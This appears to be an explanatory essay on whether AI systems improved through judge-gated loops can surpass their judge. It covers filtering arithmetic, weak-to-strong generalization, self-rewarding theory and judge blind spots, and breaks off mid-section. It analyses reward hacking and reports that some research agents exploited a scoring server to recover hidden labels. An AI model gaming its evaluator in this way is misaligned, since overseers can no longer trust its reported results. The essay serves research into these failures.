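# Whether AI systems that select their own improvements can outgrow the judge that selects them

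## How a judge-gated loop works and what it means to outgrow the judge

A judge-gated loop improves an AI system by repeated selection. The system produces candidates, which may be answers, training examples, changes to its own code or whole new versions of itself. A judge scores them, and the higher-scoring ones shape the next version, which then produces new candidates. The method is widely used. One form, reinforcement learning against an automatic checker, underpins most open reasoning models, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of errors in such checkers. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) collected 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 on AI systems that take part in their own improvement, about three quarters of them from 2026.

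The judge is often another AI model, or the same model under a different prompt, and it makes mistakes. The dispute is over whether the judge's competence limits the system it selects. One side holds that the judge improves along with the system, so the process has no fixed limit. The other holds that the judge's errors limit how far the system can improve, or accumulate, unless something outside the loop corrects them.

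The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people in all such activities "could design even better machines". Good called the result an intelligence explosion, a term now used for a rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI systems improving AI systems. In the passage, which Vernor Vinge quotes at length in *Technological Singularity*, Good does not explain how the machine would tell a better design from a worse one. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed a program that holds a formal description of its own code, hardware and goal, and rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is better than leaving the code alone. Even with unlimited computing power, such a program must ignore every improvement it cannot prove worthwhile. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025),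 in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, considered such proofs impossible in practice for most changes (an extra tool may help one coding agent and confuse another) and used benchmark tests instead. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, traces this work through to the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the productivity of an agent's whole line of descendants. Where no benchmark exists, developers now often ask a language model to judge.

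### One round

The *policy* is the model or agent that produces the candidates and that the loop is meant to improve. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) ran one round of such a loop with Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, as the policy. They started with a set of questions in mathematics, science and coding and discarded the answers. In the largest setting, the policy wrote eight solutions to each question. The same model, given different prompts, then acted as the *judge*. It checked whether each solution fitted the question, whether its facts were right and whether it was correct, running each check five times. The *gate*, the rule that turns verdicts into a decision to keep or discard a solution, required all fifteen verdicts to be favourable. Lee and Liang then trained the model on the solutions that passed.

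On two mathematics competitions not used in training, the new model scored 10.0 and 6.7 points higher than the old one. Filtering mattered in coding, where training on the unfiltered solutions left the model worse than it had been at the start. But when there were few solutions per question, a strict filter left too little to train on. A model's *generation-verification gap* is how much its outputs improve when it filters them by its own verdicts. A model without such a gap would gain nothing from this kind of filtering.

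A *closed loop* gets no *outside anchor* once it has started. An outside anchor is a signal of correctness from beyond the loop's own models, such as human labels, executed tests, a proof checker or a physical experiment. Lee and Liang's round is nearly closed, but they used problems with known answers to choose which saved copy of the trained model to keep.

*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) describes the loop using three models. A student *S* answers a query, a judge *V* accepts or rejects the answer, and a teacher *G* supplies a replacement for each rejected one. In one version the student trains only on the replacements; in another it also trains on its own accepted answers. The researchers also define an oracle *O*, the actual truth about each answer, but use it only for analysis. The student's training data depends on *V* and never on *O*, so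 training treats a wrong answer as correct if the judge accepts it. A class of wrong answers that the judge systematically accepts is a *blind spot*. A policy that learns to exploit a blind spot is *reward hacking*, meaning that its score rises without any improvement in what the score was meant to measure.

### What the gate can act on

A gate can filter answers without any training. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, sampled 64 answers per problem and kept those the judge marked correct. In Lee and Liang's round, the gate filters training data. Reinforcement learning does something similar without a hard cutoff. It uses the judge's scores as rewards, and each update makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

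The Darwin Gödel Machine gates changes to code. It starts with one coding agent built around a language model whose weights stay frozen. In each iteration, an agent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own codebase, and the benchmark then scores the new agent. The gate is loose, since any new agent that compiles and can still edit code enters the archive, and its score affects only how often it becomes a parent. After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. The agents could not change the rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents.

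Finally, a gate can act on a whole *successor*, the next version of a system, which replaces the current one if it passes. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, worked this way. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) reports that each new network was trained on 25,000 games of self-play, then played 400 games against the old network, with 55% as the threshold for replacing it. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the later program AlphaZero, which dropped this gate and kept updating a single network. A gate on successors accepts or rejects each one as a whole. If it tests only skill, what a system aims at or treats as acceptable can change from version to version without affecting the result. This change is called *value drift*.

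### Who decides what counts as better

The rules of Go determine who has won. AlphaZero played against itself, and its network learned from each game's result (a loss, a draw or a win) to predict and bring about wins. It started with no knowledge of Go or chess beyond the rules, and in chess it overtook Stockfish, a leading program of the time, after four hours of training. Scoring the final position got no harder as the players got stronger.

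A checker of this sort is a *verifier*, which means its verdict is reliable by construction. Chen and colleagues make the same distinction, reserving "judge" for learned or prompted models without that guarantee. Proof checkers are verifiers, and so are test suites within the behaviour they cover. The proof checker Lean certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to make sure that the statement captures the intended problem. Software tests let more errors through. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which, for 28.5% of sampled SWE-bench tasks, an automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was already known to be wrong.

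An essay or a research plan can't be scored by counting up a final position, as some board games can, so a person or a model has to read it and judge it. Chen and colleagues describe a benchmark of 1,099 research proposals, reconstructed from submissions to a machine-learning conference and paired with the reviewers' ratings of their soundness. Twelve leading models were too optimistic about the proposals. The reviewers' ratings are themselves human opinions, and they address only whether a given proposal is sound. They don't cover the earlier decision about which questions deserve a proposal, and Chen and colleagues know of no ranking of checkers that does.

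### Three claims

"Outgrowing the judge" can mean at least three things, and discussions of self-improvement often run them together.

In the mildest sense, a policy outgrows its judge when it produces something the judge could not have produced. This is common. Anyone who can multiply can check the factors of a large number without knowing how to find them, and the rules of chess determine who has won but don't choose moves. A judge's *level* is how well it tells good candidates from bad ones, which is a different ability from producing good ones.

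A stronger claim is that the policy becomes better than the first judge could recognise. The judge can no longer tell the policy's good outputs from its bad ones, yet the policy keeps improving. This could happen if skills the policy learned on candidates the judge can grade accurately carried over to candidates it cannot grade. To demonstrate it, an experimenter would have to keep the first judge fixed while the loop runs and test the policy against an outside standard that the loop never uses. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) gives a theoretical result that points the other way. In its statistical model, repeated retraining on filtered data converges to what the fixed checker knows, including its biases.

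The most ambitious claim is that the policy and the judge improve together with no fixed limit. The judge may be *co-trained*, meaning that developers update it as the policy improves, or it may be the policy itself in another role. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested the second approach in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They hoped the model would keep improving in both roles but thought the effect would probably saturate in practice. Chen and colleagues distinguish improvement against a fixed external standard from improvement that also changes the standard, and they place nearly all of the 1,250 papers they classify in the fixed-standard group.

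The dispute is about the two stronger claims. AlphaZero is impressive, but it is poor evidence for either claim because its results were judged by the rules of the game, which never had to improve.

### The filtering rule

Even a mediocre judge can substantially raise the share of candidates that are correct. A judge's *true-positive rate* is the share of correct candidates it accepts, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong ones it accepts. Suppose a policy is right 30% of the time and the judge's rates are 0.9 and 0.2. Out of 100 candidates, the judge accepts 27 of the 30 correct ones and 14 of the 70 wrong ones, so 27 of the 41 it accepts, or 66%, are correct.

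For any starting accuracy *p*, the correct candidates that pass make up *p* × (true-positive rate) of the total, and the wrong ones (1 − *p*) × (false-positive rate). Dividing the one by the other gives the rule:

odds of being correct after the gate = odds before × (true-positive rate ÷ false-positive rate)

*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) derives the same formula from Bayes' rule. In the example, the ratio is 4.5, so three rounds raise the odds from 0.43 (30 to 70) to 1.9, 8.7 and then 39, or accuracies of 66%, 90% and 97.5%. Going from one round to the next requires the new policy to be as accurate on fresh questions as the answers it was trained on.

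The table applies the rule to other judges, all starting from 30%. The rates for the language model and the reward model (a model trained to score answers) come from Gupta and Joshi's review. The accuracies are calculated from the rule, not measured.

| Judge | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Ratio | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.90 | 0.20 | 4.5 | 66% | 90% | 97.5% |
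| Language model on competition mathematics | 0.84 | 0.34 | 2.5 | 52% | 73% | 87% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a strict reward model | 0.61 | 0.02 | 30 | 93% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |
| Coin flip | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The strict reward model throws away 39% of the correct answers and still comes out far ahead, because the rule punishes wrong acceptances much more heavily than wrong rejections. The waste shows up as cost, since only about 20 of the first 100 candidates survive. (Its low false-positive rate comes from a test with artificially corrupted answers, which may be easier to catch than natural mistakes.)

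Reinforcement learning has a counterpart that uses the difference between the two rates instead of their ratio. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a positive difference moves the policy toward correct answers, and a larger difference moves it faster. At zero the policy drifts, and below zero it moves toward incorrect answers. The worked example has a difference of 0.7.

By the third round, the policy in the example is correct 97.5% of the time. The judge's verdicts are correct on nine in ten right answers and eight in ten wrong ones, so its accuracy cannot exceed 90%, whatever the mix of right and wrong answers. In theory, then, a policy can become more accurate than a fixed judge, at least on one kind of question. But if the policy never answers a question correctly, its odds of being right are zero, and multiplying them leaves them at zero. Once it answers every question correctly, it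 needs harder questions to improve further, and the judge's verdicts must be informative on those too.

All of this assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same while the policy changes. Aksu's theorem for repeated gates requires the gates' errors to be independent of one another, given whether the answer is correct. A judge with a blind spot violates that requirement because it misses the same mistakes in each round.

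In two studies, the judge's false-positive rate was higher when the model it judged was stronger. Zhou and colleagues had 15 models judge one another's solutions. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from a much stronger one, Qwen3-32B, so its false-positive rate was 0.32 for the weak model and 0.83 for the strong one. Since a true-positive rate cannot exceed 1, the ratio of the true-positive rate to the false-positive rate is at most 1.2 for the stronger model. With that ratio, the third round of the worked example would raise accuracy from 90% to about 91%, not 97.5%. Zhou and colleagues say the difference arises because weak models contradict themselves, while strong ones carry an early mistake through an otherwise coherent solution. Rajput and colleagues found the same pattern on school mathematics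 with gpt-4o-mini as the fixed judge. The false-positive rate was 0.12 for the smallest student model and 0.55 for one 28 times larger, then levelled off for still larger models.

Both experiments compare different models, and neither follows one policy through training. Gupta and Joshi point out that nobody has directly measured how often a policy comes to produce exploitable errors during reinforcement learning. The size of the effect in a real loop is therefore uncertain, though I would be surprised if it vanished. The effect also depends on how good the judge is. When Rajput and colleagues replaced gpt-4o-mini with gpt-4.1 or gpt-5-mini on harder problems, the false-positive rate for a mid-sized student fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.09, although gpt-4.1 rejected 46% of the answers when only 39% were wrong. A closed loop has no stronger model to use as a judge, so any such improvement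 in judging has to come from the loop itself.

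## The case that judge and policy can raise each other without a fixed limit

Optimists think the loop can supply that improvement, because the model that learns to answer is also the model that judges. As a list of premises, the argument is:

1. Recognising a better answer takes less ability than producing it.
2. One model does both, so training it to answer also trains it to judge.
3. More computation, several votes or splitting a task into parts makes the model's judgment better than its single attempt at an answer.
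4. Training on the answers this judgment selects puts it into the next policy, which then reaches in one attempt what its predecessor reached only with the extra work.
5. By premise 2 the next policy is also a better judge, so the process can repeat from a higher level.

The first premise plainly holds for factoring large numbers. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) gives a version for language models. Finding a model's most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case, so no efficient general method is known, but computing the probability of a given response is easy.

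Voting shows how premise 3 can work. Suppose a judge has a 70% chance of being right on any yes-or-no question, and its errors on repeated runs are independent. A majority of five runs is right 84% of the time, and a majority of 21 runs about 97%. But if the judge is always right on 70% of the questions and always wrong on the rest, voting leaves its accuracy at 70%.

AlphaZero is a precedent for premises 3 and 4, although it never had to rely on a fallible judge. It searched ahead from each position to find better moves than its network's first guess, then trained the network to predict what the search had found. The next search then started from better guesses.

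Even if all five premises hold, improvement in every round doesn't guarantee improvement without a fixed limit. If the first round adds 10 points, the second 5, the third 2.5 and so on, the total gain never passes 20. The optimist also needs a premise that the gains don't shrink too fast.

Any systematic gain in a round has to come from selection, which means keeping some answers and discarding others. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, ran a loop with no gate. In each of five rounds, a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, answered 3,000 factual questions and trained on all its own answers. Its accuracy on 600 separate multiple-choice questions went from 57.3% to 56.7%. Theory predicts roughly this, because when a model trains on exact samples from its own distribution, the updates cancel out on average.

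### Schaul's closed system

In the Google DeepMind position paper *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, Schaul (2024) defends the optimistic conclusion for a system sealed off from the world. An observer outside the system measures the performance of an agent learning inside it, but the agent never receives those measurements. It therefore has to learn from a proxy for the observer's standard, such as a reward function or a critic. Schaul argues that such an agent can master any desired capability under three conditions.

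- *Feedback.* The proxy must be informative enough to learn from, and it must stay aligned with what the observer wants for as long as the process runs.
- *Coverage.* The agent generates its own data, and that data must stay broad enough wherever the observer cares about performance.
- *Capacity.* The agent needs enough memory and computation. Schaul sets this condition aside on the assumption that computing power will keep growing.

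Schaul proposes that a sealed system could meet the first two conditions by using language, which an agent can both read and write, so its outputs can become its inputs. He borrows the term "language game" from Wittgenstein and defines it as a set of rules, expressible in code, under which one or more agents exchange text and each receives a numerical score at the end. Debates and negotiations fit this definition. Playing these games generates data, and the scores provide feedback.

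A score that covers everything worth learning is hard to design, but a reliable score for one narrow game is much easier, so Schaul proposes a great many narrow games rather than a single broad one. A "meta-critic" selects which of them the agent should play. It can judge a game after the agent has played it for a while, and its choices only need to do more good than harm overall. Since games are code, the agent could eventually write new ones for itself.

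This lowers the standard that the judge has to meet, which is the most useful idea in the paper. A judge is still needed, because whether a game does more good than harm depends on an outside observer's standard. Schaul suggests using a validation set of tasks as a stand-in where one is available, but that set would also be outside information, supplied at the start. He says an agent that both writes and chooses its games has no well-defined feedback, and he leaves open whether measures such as the agent's rate of learning could replace it.

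Schaul also concedes that improvement "is only limited by time, as well as gradual misalignment concerns". Reinforcement learning can correct behaviour that scores badly, but it cannot correct the score. If the proxy drifts from the observer's standard, the agent ends up reward hacking. By naming misalignment as a limit, he therefore grants much of what critics of the loop argue. He adds that no current method of training language models supplies good enough feedback. Predicting the next word is a poor match for what users want, using human preferences means the system is no longer closed, and a reward model trained on those preferences can be exploited. He would expect developers of a real superintelligent system to check the process continually and intervene.

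Schaul's worked example is a system that searches for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was an open problem when he wrote. The agent earns a point for each new proof that the proof checker Lean accepts, and it accumulates lemmas until the hypothesis comes within reach. As Schaul notes, mathematics with a proof checker avoids most of the difficulty of getting feedback, which limits what the example can show. A later training method has the same limitation, because its teacher model can see the correct answers. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) presents this method, in which the teacher guides a student in words, as an instance of Schaul's language games.

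### How a learner can pass its teacher

The argument also needs an explanation of how a policy could become better than the judgments it trains on. The simplest is that random errors average out. Suppose a teacher answers every question correctly 60% of the time and otherwise picks at random among four wrong answers, so that each wrong answer turns up 10% of the time. A student that copies these frequencies is also right 60% of the time, but one that always gives the teacher's most frequent answer is right every time.

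*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) showed this in chess. The researchers trained language models to predict the next move in records of human games, leaving out all players above a chosen rating. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500, but only at a very low sampling temperature, which makes a model stick to its most likely output. Sampling this way amounts to a majority vote among the players in the data. The paper proves that, in an idealised setting, a model that matches its data perfectly cannot beat the best of its teachers at ordinary temperatures. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. The paper attributes this to a lack of diversity in the data, since a vote removes only the mistakes on which players differ.

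Averaging answers by vote helps only once per set of questions. Once the student always gives the most common answer, its remaining errors are the ones its teachers mostly shared, so a second vote can't remove them. Harder questions could produce new random errors, but voting would remove those only if the judge gave the correct answer more often than any particular wrong one on those questions too.

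### Weak-to-strong generalization

A student can also pass its teacher because it already knows more. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI as an analogy for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels, which set a ceiling. Their measure was:

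performance gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90%, and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered half the gap. The models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining computation. The researchers also tried small steps, with each model labelling data for a slightly larger one, which is close to what premise 5 describes.

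| Task | Gap recovered by plain training | Effect of small steps |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Often above 50% for the largest students | Small gain |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some closely matched pairs | Clear gain, especially for larger students |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10% | None |

On the language benchmarks, an extra training term that reinforced the student's own confident predictions raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. The last row is the most relevant to a judge-gated loop, because a model that predicts people's preferences is a judge. Weak labels helped least on that task, and a chain of models did not help.

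The students also learned some of their supervisors' mistakes. When student and supervisor were far apart in size, the student's true accuracy on the preference task often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Larger students copied fewer of the mistakes, which gives the optimistic case some support.

But the experiment's success depends on the student being larger than the supervisor and having learned more in pretraining. Burns and colleagues say the weak supervisor only needs to draw out what the student has already learned, not teach it anything new. A loop may not have this advantage. If it trains one model on its own selected answers, the next version has the same size and pretraining as the last.

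Theorists have since worked out when the effect occurs. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies two-layer networks with random features. It finds conditions under which the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, and others under which the student gains nothing. There too, the student is the wider network. Earlier explanations all gave the student some advantage, such as more capacity, stronger regularisation or early stopping, according to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026). That paper examines a student with none of these, which is closer to self-training, but its first setting is linear regression, which is much simpler than a language model.

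Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, explain why a supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to what a student will learn from it. In their analysis of linear learners, the student inherits the errors it can represent and filters out the rest. In two of their cases, the supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student ends with an error of 3 in one and 6 in the other. Li and Cai also construct two worlds that look identical without correct labels, where training on the same supervisor helps in one and hurts in the other, so a closed loop could not determine whether the training would help.

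The largest reported gain came from AI agents doing the research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic had nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 try to improve weak-to-strong training on a set of chat preferences. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% within five days, for about $18,000. One of their best methods trained the student partly for consistency, rewarding it for preferring the same reply when the two replies were shown in reverse order.

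Wen and colleagues believe a general solution would let AI systems bootstrap on problems whose outcomes nobody can grade. Their result doesn't yet show this. The agents could submit unlimited predictions to a server that scored them against the correct labels, so the search for methods had outside feedback even though the student's training did not use it. Some agents exploited the server to recover individual labels, which the researchers had not predicted. One of the top methods improved a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, by only half a point, which was within the noise.

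### What the formal results guarantee

Huang and colleagues offer the clearest theory of how a model could improve without a teacher. They accept that a model cannot create information it does not already contain, a point that critics of the loop build on, but it may contain knowledge that doesn't appear in its ordinary answers. They call extracting this knowledge *sharpening*, which means training the model to give, in one attempt, the answers it would rate most highly if it could compare them all. In their main analysis, the rating is the probability the model assigns to the whole response.

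One version of the method draws many responses to each prompt, keeps the most probable one and trains the model on the responses it kept. With 50 responses per prompt, this raised the accuracy of a small model, Phi-3.5-Mini, by 19% on competition mathematics problems and by 2% on school mathematics, relative to its accuracy when choosing the most likely word at each step. Selection alone, with no training, beat an ordinary single sample for every reported combination of model and task. But for some models, accuracy fell as the number of responses grew, either because probability was a poor guide to correctness or because it favoured short answers with too little reasoning.

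The theory is limited by coverage, which is how much probability the model already gives its best responses. If the model gives its best response a probability of one in a thousand, a learner that only samples needs roughly a thousand tries to find it. Huang and colleagues prove that the number of samples must grow in proportion to the average of one over that probability, though active exploration can avoid this requirement for some kinds of model.

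Repeating the process does not change its target. In the reinforcement-learning version, the ideal update raises every response's probability to a power greater than one, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the power is two and three possible answers have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Over three rounds, the first answer's probability rises to 0.66, 0.87 and 0.98. This nearly doubles the model's accuracy if the first answer is correct, but if the second is correct, accuracy falls from 0.30 to 0.24, 0.11 and 0.02. The order of the answers never changes, so no number of ideal rounds would make the model prefer an answer it had ranked second. Real training does not follow this pattern exactly, because learning on one question affects the answers to others.

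Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove guarantees for the repeated process. They also define the reward as the model's own log-probability, unlike the self-rewarding models of Yuan and colleagues, which scored answers in response to a judging prompt. The main theorem limits the share of prompts on which the final model gives its own top answer a probability of 1 − δ or less. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, that share is at most

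(1 ÷ γδ√n) × [1/√*c* + √κ₀ ÷ (1 + √(*nc*))^((*T* − 1)/2)]

Here *n* is the number of samples per round and *T* is the number of rounds. κ₀ is large when the starting model gives its top answers low probability, and γ measures the lead of the top answer over the runner-up. *c* is the lowest probability that any version of the model gives to its top answer on any prompt. As *T* grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks to zero, leaving only the first. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds overcome a poor start and that improvement then levels off, as it does in experiments.

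Even this conclusion is stronger than the formula supports. Their definition of *c* includes the starting model, so √κ₀ cannot exceed 1/√*c*. The term that vanishes is therefore no larger than the one that remains, so extra rounds can at most halve the bound.

More importantly, the theorem is about confidence. The "top answer" is the one to which the final model assigns the highest probability, whether or not it is correct, so a model that was certain of a wrong answer to every question would satisfy the bound perfectly. The theorem gives conditions under which self-rewarding training settles down, but it does not show that the model gains new ability. In Sumit and colleagues' loop without a gate, confidence became a less reliable sign of correctness. Among the fifth of questions on which the model was most confident, its accuracy fell from 87% to 80% over the five rounds.

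*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) does include correctness in its theory. The paper studies methods that look for a set of answers that support one another. The algorithm repeatedly picks a question and draws a new answer based on the model's current answers to all the others. In some experiments, such methods have matched training on correct labels, which Qiu and colleagues attribute to what the model learned in pretraining. Their theorem gives a lower bound on accuracy that is tightest when the pretrained model is close to the process that generates the true answers. The theorem assumes some correct labels, and extending it to the case with none relies partly on a conjecture.

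All three theories explain how a model can get more out of what it already knows, possibly a great deal more. None of them shows that improvement has no fixed limit, so the argument depends on whether its premises hold as models improve. Judging answers has to stay easier than producing them, and training a model to answer has to keep improving its judgment of the harder candidates it now produces. The judge's mistakes must vary enough for votes and smaller steps to remove them, and training must not steer the policy toward the mistakes that remain. The gains also have to persist from round to round, on questions the policy can answer at least occasionally.

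## The case that judging errors set a ceiling or compound

Critics of the loop point to mistakes that voting can't remove because the judge makes them every time it sees a certain kind of answer. The system trains on these mistakes in every round, and the judge's overall error rate can still be low.

### Blind spots

Suppose the policy from the worked example again gets 30% of its answers correct, and a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, but this time the wrong acceptances follow a pattern. Of every 100 answers, 63 are ordinary mistakes, and the judge accepts 7 of them. Another 7 fall into a blind spot, such as proofs that assume their own conclusion, and the judge accepts them all. It therefore accepts 14 of the 70 wrong answers, which is still 20%.

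As before, each new policy produces answers in the same proportions as the answers the judge last accepted. The final column shows a judge with the same two error rates but random errors.

| Round | Correct | Ordinary mistakes | Blind-spot mistakes | Share the judge accepted | Correct, with random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 63% | 7% | – | 30% |
| 1 | 66% | 17% | 17% | 41% | 66% |
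| 2 | 76% | 2% | 22% | 78% | 90% |
| 3 | 76% | 0.3% | 24% | 90% | 97.5% |
| 4 | 74% | under 0.1% | 26% | 92% | 99.4% |
| 5 | 72% | under 0.1% | 28% | 93% | 99.9% |

After *n* rounds the three groups stand in the proportions 30 × 0.9ⁿ, 63 × (1/9)ⁿ and 7. In the first two rounds the judge removes nearly all the ordinary mistakes, and accuracy rises sharply. By the third round almost all the remaining wrong answers are in the blind spot, and the judge accepts those more often than correct ones. From then on each round multiplies the odds of being correct by about 0.9. By round 14 wrong answers outnumber right ones, and by round 22 the policy is less accurate than it was at the start.

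The judge still treats each kind of answer the same way. Its false-positive rate has risen from 0.20 to 0.56 to 0.91 only because the mix of wrong answers has changed. An error rate measured before training therefore depends on both the judge and the policy at that time. *Rate or Fate?* treats the true-positive and false-positive rates as fixed in its guarantee that wrong answers die out when the first exceeds the second. Here the difference between them falls from 0.7 to just below zero by round three. The example breaks the condition, given by Gupta and Joshi, that the judge's errors must depend only on whether the answer is correct.

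Judged only by its own acceptance rate, the loop seems to be succeeding, because the share of answers the judge accepts rises from 41% to 93%. With random errors that share would rise only to 90%, so the faulty loop looks slightly better than the sound one. Someone who knew that the judge accepts only 90% of correct answers could work out that 93% is too high, but measuring that 90% rate requires answers with known labels.

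The harm a blind spot does depends on how often the judge accepts the wrong answers in it. If this judge accepted 60% of the blind-spot answers instead of all of them, accuracy would reach 97% by round five and keep rising. If it accepted all of them but also accepted every correct answer, accuracy would rise to 81% and stay there. So a blind spot sets a ceiling only when the judge accepts blind-spot answers at least as often as correct ones. If the judge accepts them less often, the blind spot only slows improvement.

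Optimists can also point to an experiment with naturally occurring errors. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports on reinforcement learning in three families of models, using software tests that let some wrong programs through. The share of wrong programs that passed did not grow in any family. It drifted down in one, as theory predicts, and stayed flat in the other two, even with twice as much training. A flat share is roughly what one would expect from the 81% case, because fixed tests always reward the wrong programs they pass as much as correct ones. The errors in those two families set a ceiling but did not cause a collapse. Learned judges may be worse because policies eventually overoptimise them, as Gupta and Joshi note.

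A second judge would help if it missed different errors from the first, but the errors they miss may overlap too much. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* reports that tasks whose tests passed wrong programs from one model family tended to pass wrong programs from the others too, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.75. The paper attributes this to the models sharing many of their mistakes.

### What a fixed judge pulls the policy toward

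A judge can also be slightly off everywhere. Yi and colleagues work out the consequences in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*. They use linear regression, which is simple enough to allow exact results. An outcome *y* depends on some inputs *x* through unknown coefficients θ:

*y* = *x*·θ + noise

The policy is an estimate of θ, and the first estimate comes from a least-squares fit to a batch of real data. In each round, the current estimate generates artificial outcomes, the judge accepts or rejects each one, and the next estimate is fitted only to the accepted outcomes.

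The judge has its own belief about the coefficients, *c*, which Yi and colleagues call its "knowledge center". It accepts an outcome if

|*y* − *x*·*c*| ≤ *r*‖*x*‖ + *s*

where *s* is an allowance for noise. The distance between *c* and the true θ is the judge's bias. The radius *r* sets its selectivity, since a smaller radius means more rejections. The model assumes that the truth lies within *r* of the judge's belief, so this is a judge that knows roughly the right answer.

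In a single round, filtering throws out stray outcomes, which makes the estimate steadier, but it also pulls the estimate toward *c*. If the bias is small and artificial data is plentiful, the gain in steadiness outweighs the bias and the estimate improves.

Over many rounds the pull wins. The main theorem bounds the expected squared distance between the estimate and *c* after *k* rounds by

ρ²ᵏ × (squared distance at the start) + a noise term

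where ρ is less than 1. The noise term vanishes if the number of accepted outcomes keeps growing. The estimate then converges to *c*, and the judge's selectivity changes how fast it gets there but not where it ends up. What this means for accuracy depends on the bias. With none, the estimate converges on the truth. With a mild bias it improves for a while, then levels off or gets worse. A strong bias leaves it worse than it was at the start.

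Estimating a single unknown number illustrates the middle case. Suppose the true value is 10, measurements scatter around it with a standard deviation of 1, and the first estimate from real data is 9. The judge's own estimate is 11, and it accepts anything from 9.2 to 12.8. With unlimited artificial data, the estimate moves from 9 to 9.93, then to 10.32, 10.55, 10.69 and 10.79, and eventually converges to 11. It is nearly correct after one round but ends up as far above the true value as it started below it. A more lenient judge that accepts anything from 8.2 to 13.8 moves the estimate only to 9.37 in the first round, but the estimate still converges to 11.

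Yi and colleagues ran the regression loop for 60 rounds with a biased judge, and the estimate did settle on the judge's belief. They then trained a small image generator on 500 handwritten digits and retrained it 40 times on its own output. A second network, trained to tell real digits from generated ones, scored the images, and the loop kept the top 10% for each digit. In the best run, the usual measure of distance from real images fell to 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained directly on 60,000 real digits. The strongest judge was trained on those same 60,000 digits, so the generator was in effect learning from them indirectly. With judges trained on fewer real digits, the gains stopped early or reversed.

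Their text experiment tests the theorem less convincingly. A language model with 135 million parameters wrote summaries of news articles, and in each of 15 rounds the loop kept the 12.5% of summaries that shared the most words with a human-written one. The model improved and then levelled off. The judge was this word-overlap score, which Yi and colleagues also used to measure progress, so judge bias can't explain the plateau. A lack of variety might explain it, because the model always wrote the most likely next word.

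The reply to these arguments is that the theorem assumes a fixed judge, and that the ceiling comes from bias, not from error in general. If the judge in the example believes the value is 10 instead of 11 and accepts anything from 8.2 to 11.8, the estimate goes from 9 to 9.36, 9.57, 9.71, 9.80 and on to 10, even though the judge still passes values almost two units off. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) argues similarly that in training language models, independent random disagreements cancel over many updates, while systematic bias adds up.

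The reply is correct, but Yi and colleagues consider a perfectly unbiased judge unrealistic, so an optimist still has to explain why the bias would shrink as the loop runs. The theorem doesn't explain this. To keep the mathematics tractable, Yi and colleagues also arrange the artificial data so that each direction in the space of coefficients evolves separately, which means that what the policy learns about one direction can't correct its error in another. The model would therefore miss any carryover of skill from questions the judge grades well to questions it grades badly, which is something optimists care about.

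### The information argument

A more sweeping objection would apply even to a judge with no bias: a sealed loop can't learn anything about the world that it didn't already contain. The mathematics behind it is the *data processing inequality*. The *mutual information* between two things, written *I*(*X*; *Y*), is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, on average. If *Z* comes from *Y* by any computation, with or without random numbers, and the computation has no other access to *X*, then

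*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*)

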